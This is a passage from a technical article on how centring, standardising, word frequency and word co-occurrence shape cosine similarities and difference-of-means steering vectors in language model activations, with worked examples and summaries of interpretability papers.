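The simplest remedy is centring, which subtracts the mean, here (100, 0), from every activation. This leaves (−10, 1), (−10, −1), (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosines now vary, but they still depend mostly on the first entry. The cosine is 0.98 between the first two activations, which differ only in the second entry, and −0.98 between the first and third, which differ only in the first entry.

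We can also remove the top principal components after centring. In this example the first component is the first axis, so removing it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Cosine similarity now depends entirely on the second entry, which is what we want only if the first entry carried nothing of interest.

Standardising instead divides each centred entry by its standard deviation. This gives (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both entries now count equally, and both pairs above have a cosine of 0. Standardising is whitening without the rotation, so it works best when the outliers lie along individual axes.

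Timkey and van Schijndel compared the remedies by how well the resulting cosines matched human ratings of word similarity. Standardising was the most reliable and helped everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers vary a lot, as in the example. Removing seven components failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, though in RoBERTa removing one worked better.

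Centring can even create a shared component. In the invented model where one token in 128 has the value 200, the mean over all tokens is 200/128, or 1.56, along that axis. Subtracting it leaves every ordinary activation with −1.56 there, which raises the cosine between any two of them from 0 to 0.71. A difference of means isn't safe either if it averages over all tokens and the texts differ in length. With 50-token fearful texts and 100-token calm ones, the means along this axis are 4 and 2, so the fear vector gains a component of length 2 unrelated to fear. It's safer to exclude massive activations before computing any mean.

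### What centring does for steering

A steering vector made by averaging a model's activations on one set of texts is mostly the average activation on any text. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) showed this for GPT-2-XL in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. They averaged its activations on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then found the vocabulary entries whose vectors had the largest dot products with each average. All three averages gave the same top five: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the mean activation on a sample of general text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

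Centring also improved steering. In one experiment, researchers averaged activations on examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to GPT-J's activations so that the model would perform the task without examples. Centring raised accuracy across six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15, with most of the gain coming from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation. It didn't help at every layer, and a layer's degree of anisotropy didn't predict whether centring would help there.

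The comparison was with vectors made without any subtraction, so it doesn't show that centring improves ordinary difference-of-means vectors. Those already subtract one mean from another, which cancels anything that all activations share equally. Jorgensen and colleagues suspected that this is partly why contrastive methods work. In practice, centring is useful for concepts like "fantasy" that have no clear opposite, because it doesn't need one.

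### Five ways to build a concept vector

Although a difference of means cancels what all activations share, it can introduce a new common component. Suppose a researcher builds many concept vectors by subtracting the same baseline mean μ₀ from the mean μᵢ for each concept. If μ̄ is the average of all the μᵢ, then

μᵢ − μ₀ = (μᵢ − μ̄) + (μ̄ − μ₀)

The last term is the same for every concept. If the concepts are all mathematical and the baseline texts are about cooking and law, it is roughly the difference between mathematics and everything else.

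In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) measured the size of this term for 136 mathematical concepts, such as rings and metric spaces. A language model wrote 35 to 90 usable texts per concept, and Gangloff built each concept's vector in five ways from the activations at the last token. The results below are for two DeepSeek reasoning models. Separation is the probability that a text about a concept scores higher on that concept's vector than a text about something else does, so 0.5 is chance.

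| What is subtracted or removed | Mean cosine, 7B model | Separation, 7B model | Mean cosine, 32B model | Separation, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mathematical texts | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| General mathematical texts | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| General mathematical texts, then the direction for mathematics | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| General mathematical texts, then the top 10 principal components | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
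| The mean over all concepts (centring) | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.74 |

Gangloff reports a mean cosine of 0.68 to 0.84 across four models for vectors with a single baseline, although the highest value in the table is 0.82. Two unrelated concepts could therefore have a cosine of 0.8 just because both are mathematical. Centring reduced the mean cosine to 0.00.

The mean cosine poorly predicts how well the vectors separate concepts. Vectors that were still nearly parallel after ten principal components were removed separated the concepts about as well as the centred ones. Centring made a bigger difference when Gangloff compared concepts with one another. With the non-mathematical baseline, the 7B model's texts about one structure had a relative score of 0.98 on a closely related structure and 0.91 on an unrelated one. After centring, the scores were 0.76 and −0.03.

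Centring had mixed effects on steering. Gangloff ran each steered text through the unsteered model and measured how far the activations had moved along the concept vector, in standard deviations. On simple questions, such as how many seconds there are in a week, centred vectors moved the text further towards the concept than uncentred ones did (0.13 against 0.00 in the smaller model and 0.35 against 0.25 in the larger). On texts about a special case of the concept, the uncentred vectors had the larger effect (0.28 against 0.05 in the smaller model), but they moved the special case almost as much as the concept. A second language model, used as a judge, didn't rate the steered texts as more about the concept with either kind of vector.

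At very high strength, the uncentred vectors made the model write almost nothing but connectives, such as "So", "Therefore", "Then" and "Let". Their common component seems to represent the style of a mathematical derivation, and someone who steered with only one of the vectors could easily have mistaken that style for part of its concept.

### Opposites that centring creates

The mean cosine of 0.00 after centring was bound to come out near zero whatever the model had learned. Centred vectors v₁, …, v_K add up to the zero vector, so the squared length of their sum is zero. Expanding it gives one term for each vector and one for each ordered pair:

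0 = Σ |vᵢ|² + Σ vᵢ·vⱼ (over i ≠ j)

If every vector has length r, the first sum is Kr². The second has K(K − 1) terms that average r² times the mean cosine, so

mean cosine = −1/(K − 1)

If n concept vectors have equal lengths after their shared mean is subtracted, the average cosine similarity between pairs is −1/(n − 1). This is −0.007 for 136 concepts, −0.5 for three and −1 for two. Two centred vectors always have equal lengths, because one is half the difference between the two concepts' means and the other is the same vector reversed. Centring any two concepts on their own midpoint therefore makes them exact opposites, whether they are "happy" and "sad" or "happy" and "Tuesday".

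In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) proves the identity and describes having been misled by it. In an earlier version of the work, Abrahao sorted words into ten categories and found a mean cosine of about −0.10 between the category centres. A regular simplex, the arrangement that spreads ten directions as evenly as possible, has a cosine of −0.111, so Abrahao took this as evidence that the model had learned such an arrangement. Random groupings of the same words matched the simplex value as well or better. Abrahao now advises ignoring the mean and comparing the spread of the individual cosines around it with the spread for meaningless groupings.

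The individual cosines also depend on which other concepts are in the set. Suppose the mean activation is (2, 1) for fear and (2, −1) for anger. Centring these two alone gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. If we add calm, with a mean of (−1, 0), the centred vectors for fear and anger become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If we then add three more pleasant emotions that also have a mean of (−1, 0), the overall mean is zero and the cosine is 0.6. Fear and anger thus appear opposite, unrelated or similar depending on the set, even though the model and the texts about them stay the same. Researchers should therefore fix the set in advance and report it.

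### Happy and sad in small models

In Jeong's (2026) *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, what a cosine similarity seems to mean depends on the choice of baseline. Jeong had small open models write ten stories for each of 20 emotions, averaged the middle-layer activations halfway through the stories, and subtracted the mean activation for neutral text. The resulting vectors steered the models, with a separate emotion classifier detecting the expected change in 37 of 40 comparisons.

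Their cosines were harder to interpret. In SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the mean cosine between emotions was 0.96 a quarter of the way through the network, 0.36 halfway through, and 0.93 at the end. No model gave a negative cosine for any pair of opposite emotions. The lowest value for happy and sad was 0.32, in SmolLM2. Taken at face value, that value means the model represents happiness and sadness as somewhat similar.

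Jeong then measured the cosines between 20 neutral factual sentences, which averaged 0.81 in SmolLM2. Against that baseline, a cosine of 0.32 looks like a clear separation, and Jeong suggests that a weak contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions may exist, compressed into the positive range. In Gemma-3 1B, the cosines between neutral sentences averaged 0.99, so even a very high cosine between two emotions would be unremarkable.

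This comparison is imperfect, however, because the baseline describes activations on single sentences, while the emotion vectors have had a neutral mean subtracted, which should remove much of what all activations share. The emotion vectors still share whatever distinguishes emotional stories from neutral text. A better baseline is the average cosine similarity between pairs of emotion vectors, which is 0.36. The similarity between happy and sad is barely below that.

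If Jeong had subtracted the mean over all 20 emotions instead, the centring identity implies that the average cosine between pairs would have fallen from 0.36 to roughly −0.05. If happy and sad overlap with the common component about as much as the other emotions do, their cosine would have fallen from 0.32 to about −0.11, which would suggest that the model hardly represents them as opposites.

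## Word frequency in activation geometry

Subtracting a mean removes what all activations share, but not properties that vary from word to word, such as frequency. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) report that "the" makes up about 6% of English text, and "isotropy" about three words in every hundred million. If the words for one concept are rarer than the words a researcher compares them with, the resulting vector may partly reflect rarity.

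### How training leaves a trace of frequency

Many models use separate vectors for input tokens and for predicting words. In those models, the training data changes a token's input vector only when that token appears. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) tracked the input vectors of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B through training. The vectors for common words settled quickly, while those for rare words kept some of the pattern of their random starting values. Words of similar frequency also moved closer together, even after the vectors' match with human judgements of meaning had levelled off. Two words can therefore have a higher cosine partly because both are rare. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) warned of the same effect in older word vectors.

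The vectors used for prediction change at every step. If λ is again the final activation, γ(y) the stored vector for word y and P(y) the word's predicted probability, a plain gradient step moves each γ(y) by a multiple of

(1 − P(y)) λ if y was the next word, and −P(y) λ if it wasn't

A rare word is almost never the next word, so nearly all of its steps point away from the current λ. Because final activations tend to share a large component, these steps have similar directions, and rare words end up bunched together. Gao, He and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019) after finding that almost any two word vectors in a translation model had a positive cosine. They also proved that if some direction has a negative dot product with every final activation, the loss keeps falling as the vector of a word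 that never occurs in training grows without limit along that direction. They proposed penalizing the cosines between word vectors, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that this is not enough to prevent the problem.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) argues that the explanation is incomplete. The probabilities add up to 1, so the steps above add up to zero over the whole vocabulary. Plain gradient descent can therefore move rare words one way and common words another, but it can't shift the average word vector. But most language models are trained with the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by a running estimate of its usual size. For a word 100 times rarer, this makes the steps about ten times larger relative to the gradient. Suppose the plain steps are +0.2λ for a common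 word and −0.1λ for each of two rare words. These add up to zero, but if Adam multiplies the rare words' steps by ten, the total becomes −1.8λ and the average moves.

To test this, they trained models of up to 2.6 billion parameters with a version of Adam that uses one shared estimate for all words. In the smallest model, when trained on the most data, this change reduced the length of the mean of the word vectors from 82% of a typical vector's length to 3%. The correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings rose from 0.05 to 0.57. The correlation between a vector's length and the word's frequency went from −0.66 to 0.77, so even its sign depends on the optimiser. The model's prediction loss improved only slightly, from 3.03 to 2.97.

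### Common words in BERT

Activations also depend on context, and common words occur in more varied contexts. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) measured how this affects cosine similarity in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They used 5,423 pairs of sentences that contain the same word. Experts had labeled whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For each pair, the researchers averaged the word's activations over the last four layers in each sentence, then computed the cosine between the two averages.

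Cosine similarity fell as the word's frequency in BERT's training data rose, both for pairs where the word had the same meaning and for pairs where it had different meanings. Frequency alone explained 13% of the variance in the first group and 14% in the second. Common words tend to have more senses, and the effect remained when the regression included the number of dictionary senses, the part of speech, and whether the word had the same form in both sentences.

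Zhou and colleagues then counted a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine exceeded 0.8, the threshold that had worked best on the training pairs. In the most frequent tenth of the examples, experts labeled 54% of pairs as having the same meaning, but only 25% exceeded the threshold. A second dataset, with human ratings from 1 to 10, showed a similar effect for pairs of different words. A simple correction, adding frequency to a linear model that predicted the ratings from cosines, raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

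Their proposed explanation is that a common word's activations are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, they found the smallest ball containing the activations from ten occurrences. The ball's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

Zhou and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show how a larger ball can lower cosines. An arrow from the origin just touches the edge of the ball. If the radius is a quarter of the distance from the origin to the ball's centre, the ball spans 29 degrees as seen from the origin, and every point in it has a cosine above 0.8 with the arrow. If the radius is half that distance, the ball spans 60 degrees, and points more than 37 degrees from the arrow have cosines below 0.8. The argument assumes that the ball still touches the arrow as it grows, and that the points spread through it in the same way. They acknowledge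 that the argument doesn't explain why common words are less similar to themselves.

The earlier calculation with a common vector applies here. If each of a word's activations is the sum of a shared vector of length m and its own deviation of length s, and the deviations are perpendicular to the shared vector and to each other, then any two activations have a cosine similarity of m²/(m² + s²). With m = 2, this is 0.8 for s = 1 and 0.5 for s = 2.

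The low cosines may not be errors. The experts judged only the word's sense, but an activation also reflects grammar and the surrounding words, which may differ more for common words. If so, the cosine is a fair measure of how much the activations differ, even though it measures sense poorly.

### Other models

The BERT result doesn't clearly extend to other models. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) compared words for the same concept across pairs of languages in two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large, and found higher cosines for more frequent concepts. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found a slight tendency for words of similar frequency to have similar vectors in BERT, but not in GPT-2. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) found that the input vectors of frequent tokens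 stay closer to their average position during training, with a correlation of about −0.5. This doesn't contradict the wide spread in BERT, because an input vector is the same in every context. None of these papers repeats Zhou and colleagues' comparison with human judgements in a current text-generating model, so the 54% and 25% figures have been shown only for BERT.

### Readable without being dominant

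Delisle and Tan provide evidence that token frequency is not the main thing cosines measure in the middle layers of eight models. They trained linear regressions to predict the logarithm of the current token's frequency and tested them on separate articles. The regressions explained between 91.5% and 94.5% of the variance when given the full activation, but at most 1.4% when given only the first principal component. They still explained between 91.5% and 94.0% when that component was removed from the activation.

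A model with two entries per activation shows how this can happen. Suppose the first entry has a standard deviation of 100 and is unrelated to frequency, while the second equals the log frequency and has a standard deviation of 1. Frequency then accounts for 0.01% of the variance, and the first principal component contains no information about it. A regression can still predict frequency perfectly by giving the first entry zero weight. Cosine similarity uses both entries, and the first is so much larger that the result barely reflects frequency. The standard way to improve cosines when one component dominates is to remove that component, but here that leaves only frequency, so it can make frequency effects worse.

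The frequency signal is stronger in real models than in this example. Delisle and Tan also ran the regressions on single random directions orthogonal to the first component, and the better ones explained between 2% and 11% of the variance. That would be unlikely in spaces of 768 or more dimensions if frequency were confined to a few low-variance directions.

In Pythia-1.4B, the absolute value of the first component has a rank correlation of about 0.54 with word frequency. A linear regression misses this relationship, probably because a few enormous values determine its fit, whereas ranks also reflect small differences among ordinary tokens. The high scores may overstate how far the model represents frequency itself. The same common words fill both the training and the test articles, so a regression with thousands of inputs could partly learn to map individual words to their frequencies. A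 stricter test would use words absent from the training articles.

Frequency matters differently at the last layer, where the activation is used to predict the next word. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models and found that each had between 4 and 38 entries with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. When they set the 36 such entries in Pythia-12B to zero, its accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only those 36 entries, it predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the". Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen models behaved similarly, but removing the entries barely changed accuracy in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, and StableLM-12B lost accuracy without predicting a wider range of tokens. Where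 such entries account for most of the cosine similarity between two final activations, the similarity may be high mainly because the model gives common words a higher probability in both contexts.

Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, found that the component shared by a model's states partly reflects word frequency. The model has one recurrent layer that updates a single state vector at each token, whereas a transformer has a stack of layers. The shared component is the average state, which has a length of 107, compared with about 132 for a typical state. Converting this average into word scores puts common tokens in the top ten, including the comma, "and", "the" and "to", and the scores have a rank correlation of 0.46 with word frequency in the training data. States 1,500 tokens apart still have a cosine of about 0.65, close to the 0.66 (107²/132²) given by the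 formula for a fixed vector plus deviations.

Wang trained one copy of the model, with 130 million parameters, and didn't test the effect of removing the average. The model predicts directly from its state at every step, so the state's closest counterpart in a transformer is the last layer. The average activations from GPT-2-XL in the previous section gave words like "unthinkable" and "enormous", which are not among the most common in English.

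### Frequency in a difference of means

Suppose that every activation includes the word's log frequency (in base 10) multiplied by a direction u of length 1. A researcher builds a vector for formality by subtracting the mean activation for words like "start" and "buy" from the mean for words like "commence" and "purchase". If the formal words are about 30 times rarer on average, she gets

v = c − 1.5u

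where c is the direction for formality. If c also has length 1 and is at right angles to u, the cosine of v is only 0.55 with c but −0.83 with u. She then builds a vector for medical language from equally rare words and gets d − 1.5u. Even if c and d are at right angles, the cosine between the two vectors is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. Collecting more words doesn't help, because the gap in frequency isn't noise. Nor does centring, because subtracting the same mean from both sets leaves their difference unchanged.

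She can instead choose formal and informal words so that both sets have the same distribution of frequencies. This works even if frequency affects activations in a complicated way. But formal words are rare partly because most situations are informal, so matching frequencies leaves her with common formal words like "require" and rare informal ones like "skedaddle". The resulting vector may not represent ordinary formality well.

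Regression lets her keep all the words. She predicts each entry of the activation from the word's log frequency and whether the word is formal. The coefficients for formality form her vector, which estimates the difference between formal and informal words of equal frequency. This assumes that frequency has a linear effect, and if the two sets barely overlap in frequency, the estimate relies on extrapolation. The frequency term also absorbs the effects of anything else that correlates with frequency, such as the difference between grammatical words and nouns. Deleting the component of v along u is cruder, since it also deletes any part of formality that lies in that direction. An adjusted analysis may also measure something different from the original. *Where meanings converge and diverge* adjusted for frequency using English frequencies for words in 81 languages, and the adjusted analysis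 had a different outcome variable from the main one, so the paper cautions that the adjustment doesn't show the main result to be independent of frequency.

Frequency-weighted whitening changes the metric instead. Ordinary whitening of a vocabulary counts every word once, so thousands of rare words determine the mean and the covariance. Yokoi and colleagues weight each word by how often it occurs in text. With GloVe, an older set of word vectors, this raised the score on a sentence similarity test from 46.2 to 66.9, while ordinary whitening raised it to 52.2. Activations from running text already reflect how often each word occurs, so the weighting matters mainly for stored word vectors or for activations from a word list. The method shrinks directions along which common words vary a lot. That may be undesirable for concepts such as negation or tense, which English expresses largely through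 common words. It also rescales u without removing it, so v would still contain some frequency.

Rarity can also determine whether a direction exists at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on OLMo and GPT-J in which linear representations of factual relations formed only if the subject and object had appeared together often enough in training. Matching individual words by frequency would not control for this, because two common words may rarely appear together.

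## Topic and word co-occurrence in activation geometry

Two equally common words can appear in very different contexts. "Oven" tends to appear near "roast", and "jury" near "acquit". A model trained to predict words from their surroundings is likely to give "oven" and "roast" similar vectors, because much the same words surround both. So two vectors can have a high cosine similarity just because they come from the same topic, even when the concepts they represent are unrelated or opposed.

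### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts are a poor measure of how closely two words are associated. "The" appears near "oven" more often than "roast" does, because "the" appears near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

Here P(w, c) is the probability that a pair of nearby words, picked at random from the text, consists of w and c, while P(w) and P(c) are each word's overall share of the text. PMI is zero if the two words appear together as often as they would if they were independent, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

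In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that word2vec, the software behind the king and queen example, implicitly computes this quantity. Its most popular method gives each word one vector w for its own occurrences and another vector c for its appearances in the context of other words. For every real pair in the text, the method generates k fake pairs with random context words. Training then adjusts the vectors so that w·c gives the log odds that a pair is real. Real pairs occur in proportion to P(w, c) and fake ones in proportion to k P(w) P(c), so the best value is

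w·c = log [P(w, c) / (k P(w) P(c))] = PMI(w, c) − log k

The formula is exact only if the vectors have enough entries for each dot product to take a value independently of the others. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words and their vectors had at most 1,000 entries, so the vectors only approximate the PMI table, and the approximation is weighted towards frequent pairs. The formula also relates a word to a context, whereas cosine similarity usually compares two words. Levy and Goldberg said they knew of no formal proof that words with similar contexts get similar vectors.

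### Four words and two topics

Suppose a collection of texts uses only four words and has equal amounts of text about cooking and law. Each text has a single topic, which sets the probability of every word in it, regardless of word order.

| Word | Share of cooking texts | Share of legal texts | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| oven | 60% | 15% | 37.5% |
| roast | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| jury | 15% | 60% | 37.5% |
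| acquit | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |

If we pick two words at random from the same text, the probability of "oven" and then "roast" is ½(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.05), or 0.064. If the words were independent and had the same overall shares, the probability would be 0.375 × 0.125, or 0.047. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.36, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is 0.31. For "oven" and "jury", the ratio is 0.64 and the PMI is −0.45. Every other pair has a PMI of 0.31 if its words belong to the same topic and −0.45 if they don't.

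The simplest vector for a word is the list of its PMIs with all four words:

- oven and roast: (0.31, 0.31, −0.45, −0.45)
- jury and acquit: (−0.45, −0.45, 0.31, 0.31)

The cosine similarity is 1 between "oven" and "roast" and −0.93 between "oven" and "jury". "Oven" is three times as common as "roast", and "oven" and "jury" are both nouns, but neither fact affects the cosine.

### What counts as context

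Grammar disappeared from the example because a word's context was everything else in the text. In *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* (2014), Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on Wikipedia with different definitions of context. One version used the five words on either side. Another used grammatical relations, so that in "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope" the contexts of "discovers" are "scientist" as its subject, "star" as its object and "telescope" as its instrument. These were some of the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity:

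| Word | Context: five words on either side | Context: grammatical relations |
|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | Dumbledore, Hallows, half-blood, Malfoy, Snape | Sunnydale, Collinwood, CalArts, Greendale, Millfield |
| Florida | Gainesville, Fla, Jacksonville, Tampa, Lauderdale | Texas, Louisiana, Georgia, California, Carolina |
| dancing | singing, dance, dances, dancers, tap-dancing | singing, rapping, breakdancing, miming, busking |

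The nearest neighbours of Hogwarts came from the Harry Potter books when word vectors were trained on nearby words, but were mostly other schools when the vectors were trained on grammatical relations. Some words changed less, such as Batman, whose neighbours were other superheroes in both versions. The same pattern appeared when Levy and Goldberg used cosines to rank pairs of similar words above pairs that were merely related. Grammatical contexts did best, followed by a window of two words on either side and then a window of five.

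A language model uses both topic and grammatical role to predict the next word. After "the chef opened the" and "the judge addressed the", the next word is probably a noun, but a different noun in each case. At the last layer, contexts with similar likely next words generally need similar activations. The cosine similarity between two activations therefore reflects both topic and grammatical role, without separating their contributions.

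### Circles and lines from co-occurrence

Co-occurrence can also produce shapes more complex than clusters. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses co-occurrence to explain why models arrange months in a circle and historical years along a curve.

Suppose that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the number of months between them. In the table of these values, each row is then the previous row shifted by one place. The principal components of such a table are always waves: a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year, another pair that complete two cycles, and so on. After centring, the vector for month number i is

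(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …), with θ = 30° × i

If co-occurrence falls off smoothly as the gap between months grows, a₁ is the largest coefficient, and the first two entries trace a circle. Using only those entries, the cosine is 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0 for months three apart and −1 for months six apart. January and July are exact opposites in these entries only because texts mention them together less often than other pairs.

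Years don't repeat in a cycle, so their waves trace an open curve with ripples. This also explains why a linear probe can recover a year or a city's latitude from a word vector. The slowest wave gives a rough position, and each faster wave makes it more precise.

The proofs apply to word embeddings that have enough dimensions to reproduce the co-occurrence table exactly, and they assume that co-occurrence depends only on distance. The simplest version also assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but in Wikipedia about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues prove a version without that assumption, but when they estimate the waves from the raw table, typically only the relative sizes are right, not the absolute ones. Co-occurrence in real texts also does not always depend only on distance. The two world wars put kinks in the curve of years, and "May" is off the circle because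 it is also a verb.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. To remove the apparent cause, they set every co-occurrence between two months to its chance level and computed new word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order, because much of the vocabulary is seasonal. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more with "August", so the remaining co-occurrences are enough to put the months in order. A few highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

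This experiment changed the statistics behind the word embeddings, not the training data of a language model, so the evidence that the same explanation applies to Gemma is the resemblance between the shapes. The theory also doesn't cover how Gemma's activation for "May" moves back towards the circle from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that the word means the month. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to hierarchies of concepts.

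### A theorem about topics

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, August 2026) supplied much of the proof that Levy and Goldberg had found missing, for texts that follow a topic model. In this model, each document mixes K topics in its own proportions, and its words are drawn independently from that mixture. The proof requires that no topic is redundant, that the mixtures vary enough between documents, and that every word occurs somewhere. The word vectors must also exactly reproduce a table with entries P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) − 1, which is close to PMI but has no logarithm.

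Let b(w) be the list of word w's shares in each topic, divided by its overall share. For "oven" this is (1.6, 0.4) and for "jury" (0.4, 1.6). The squared distance between the vectors of two words w and u is then

(b(w) − b(u))ᵀ Σ (b(w) − b(u))

where Σ is the covariance of the topic proportions across documents. Two words whose shares are in the same proportion across topics get identical vectors. If "acquit" and "convict" both appear four times as often in legal texts as in cooking texts, for instance, nothing in their vectors shows that they are opposites.

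With K topics, the vectors need only K − 1 dimensions, so two topics need only one number per word. In the example, that number is 0.6 for "oven" and "roast" and −0.6 for "jury" and "acquit". A word only 10% more common in cooking texts than overall would get 0.1, and its cosine with "oven" would still be 1. Cosine similarity here shows which topic a word is more common in, but not by how much.

Freyaldenhoven also proves that if every pair of words sometimes appears together, vectors matching word2vec's actual target, which includes the logarithm, preserve these distances up to a bounded distortion. Trained vectors only approximate that target, and the framework does not cover transformers. The most important limitation is the assumption of independent draws, which leaves out word order and grammar. The theorem therefore shows that topic is enough to produce this geometry, but not that it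 accounts for most of the geometry in a real model.

In this model, whatever word vectors are used, the expected average of a document's word vectors is a weighted average of one point per topic, with the document's topic proportions as the weights. The difference between the averages for two sets of documents therefore depends only on how their topic proportions differ.

### Average attention in transformers

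Because of attention, a transformer's activations need not follow co-occurrence as closely as word2vec's vectors do. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how much attention each kind of token pays on average to every other kind. They then predicted each token's mean activation by applying these averages layer by layer, starting from the input vectors. The predictions followed the actual means in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, with no parameters fitted to the activations.

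Average attention correlates strongly with co-occurrence, but predictions built from co-occurrence were worse than those built from average attention. So co-occurrence seems to affect these averages largely through what the model has learned to attend to.

Adler and colleagues found that early in training, they could replace every attention head in three Pythia models with its average behaviour without raising the prediction loss. This stopped working around when the models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the same text. A trained model therefore does a lot of computation that depends on the particular context. But a difference-of-means vector averages over many texts, so it probably retains more of the typical behaviour than of the computation specific to each text.

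### Why simple features dominate cosines

A model can compute many features equally well even though a few of them account for most of the variance in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and both had the same role in the output. According to a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, the easy feature still accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one for only around 5%.

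These shares largely determine the cosines. Suppose centred activations all have length 1, each feature is present half the time, and the rest of each activation is unrelated from one input to the next. The average cosine is then 0.50 − 0.05, or 0.45, for two inputs that match on the easy feature and differ on the hard one, and −0.45 for two that match on the hard feature and differ on the easy one. Someone who looked only at cosines would conclude that the network doesn't use the hard feature.

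That conclusion would be wrong, because when Lampinen and colleagues added the difference vector for the hard feature, the network changed its answer about that feature and not about the other. Steering the hard feature also took a smaller change to the activations than steering the other one.

Part of the gap comes from learning order, since training the hard feature first narrowed it. Another part arises because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Rare features also accounted for less variance than common ones, partly for arithmetic reasons. If two features shift the activation equally far, one present in 10% of inputs contributes 36% as much variance as one present in 50% (0.09 against 0.25).

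Topic seems to be the kind of feature this bias favours. Many individual words indicate it, it is relevant to almost every text, and models learn corpus-wide averages early. But Lampinen and colleagues didn't measure topic in a large language model, and their results include exceptions. In one family of image networks, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. In transformers that read sentences from a simplified English grammar, sentence structure dominated in one part of the model and noun identity in another.

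### Word associations or concepts

Critics conclude that much of the geometry attributed to concepts only reflects which words tend to occur together. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by repeating four published analyses with fixed word vectors instead of a language model. Each name, sentence or story was represented by the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order and context.

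| Property | Result with fixed word vectors |
|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | 50–59% of variance explained |
| Year of death of historical figures | 42–57% of variance explained |
| Pain against matched control sentences | 0.85–0.88 separation |
| Twelve emotions in stories that don't name them | 0.84–0.88 separation |

Separation has the same meaning as in Gangloff's study of mathematical concepts, with 0.5 as chance. The pain and emotion results come from difference-of-means directions, built the same way as the fear vector in this article's invented example. Leaving the word "fear" out of the stories doesn't remove the association, because frightening stories share many other words.

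Language models did better on several tests. In the original study, Llama-2 explained 88–91% of the variance for places. Barenholtz found that most of this advantage came from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century, and that no method ordered items well within those groups. Vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places or people with the same name, matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models contain nothing more, and notes that the comparison doesn't cover evidence from interventions.

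Defenders can accept all these numbers, because if texts about nearby cities use similar words due to the cities' shared climate and language, word associations contain information about geography, and learning them is one way of learning about the world. Karkada and colleagues add that models use the resulting shapes, for instance to do arithmetic with months. The experiment in which Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve of weekdays supports this.

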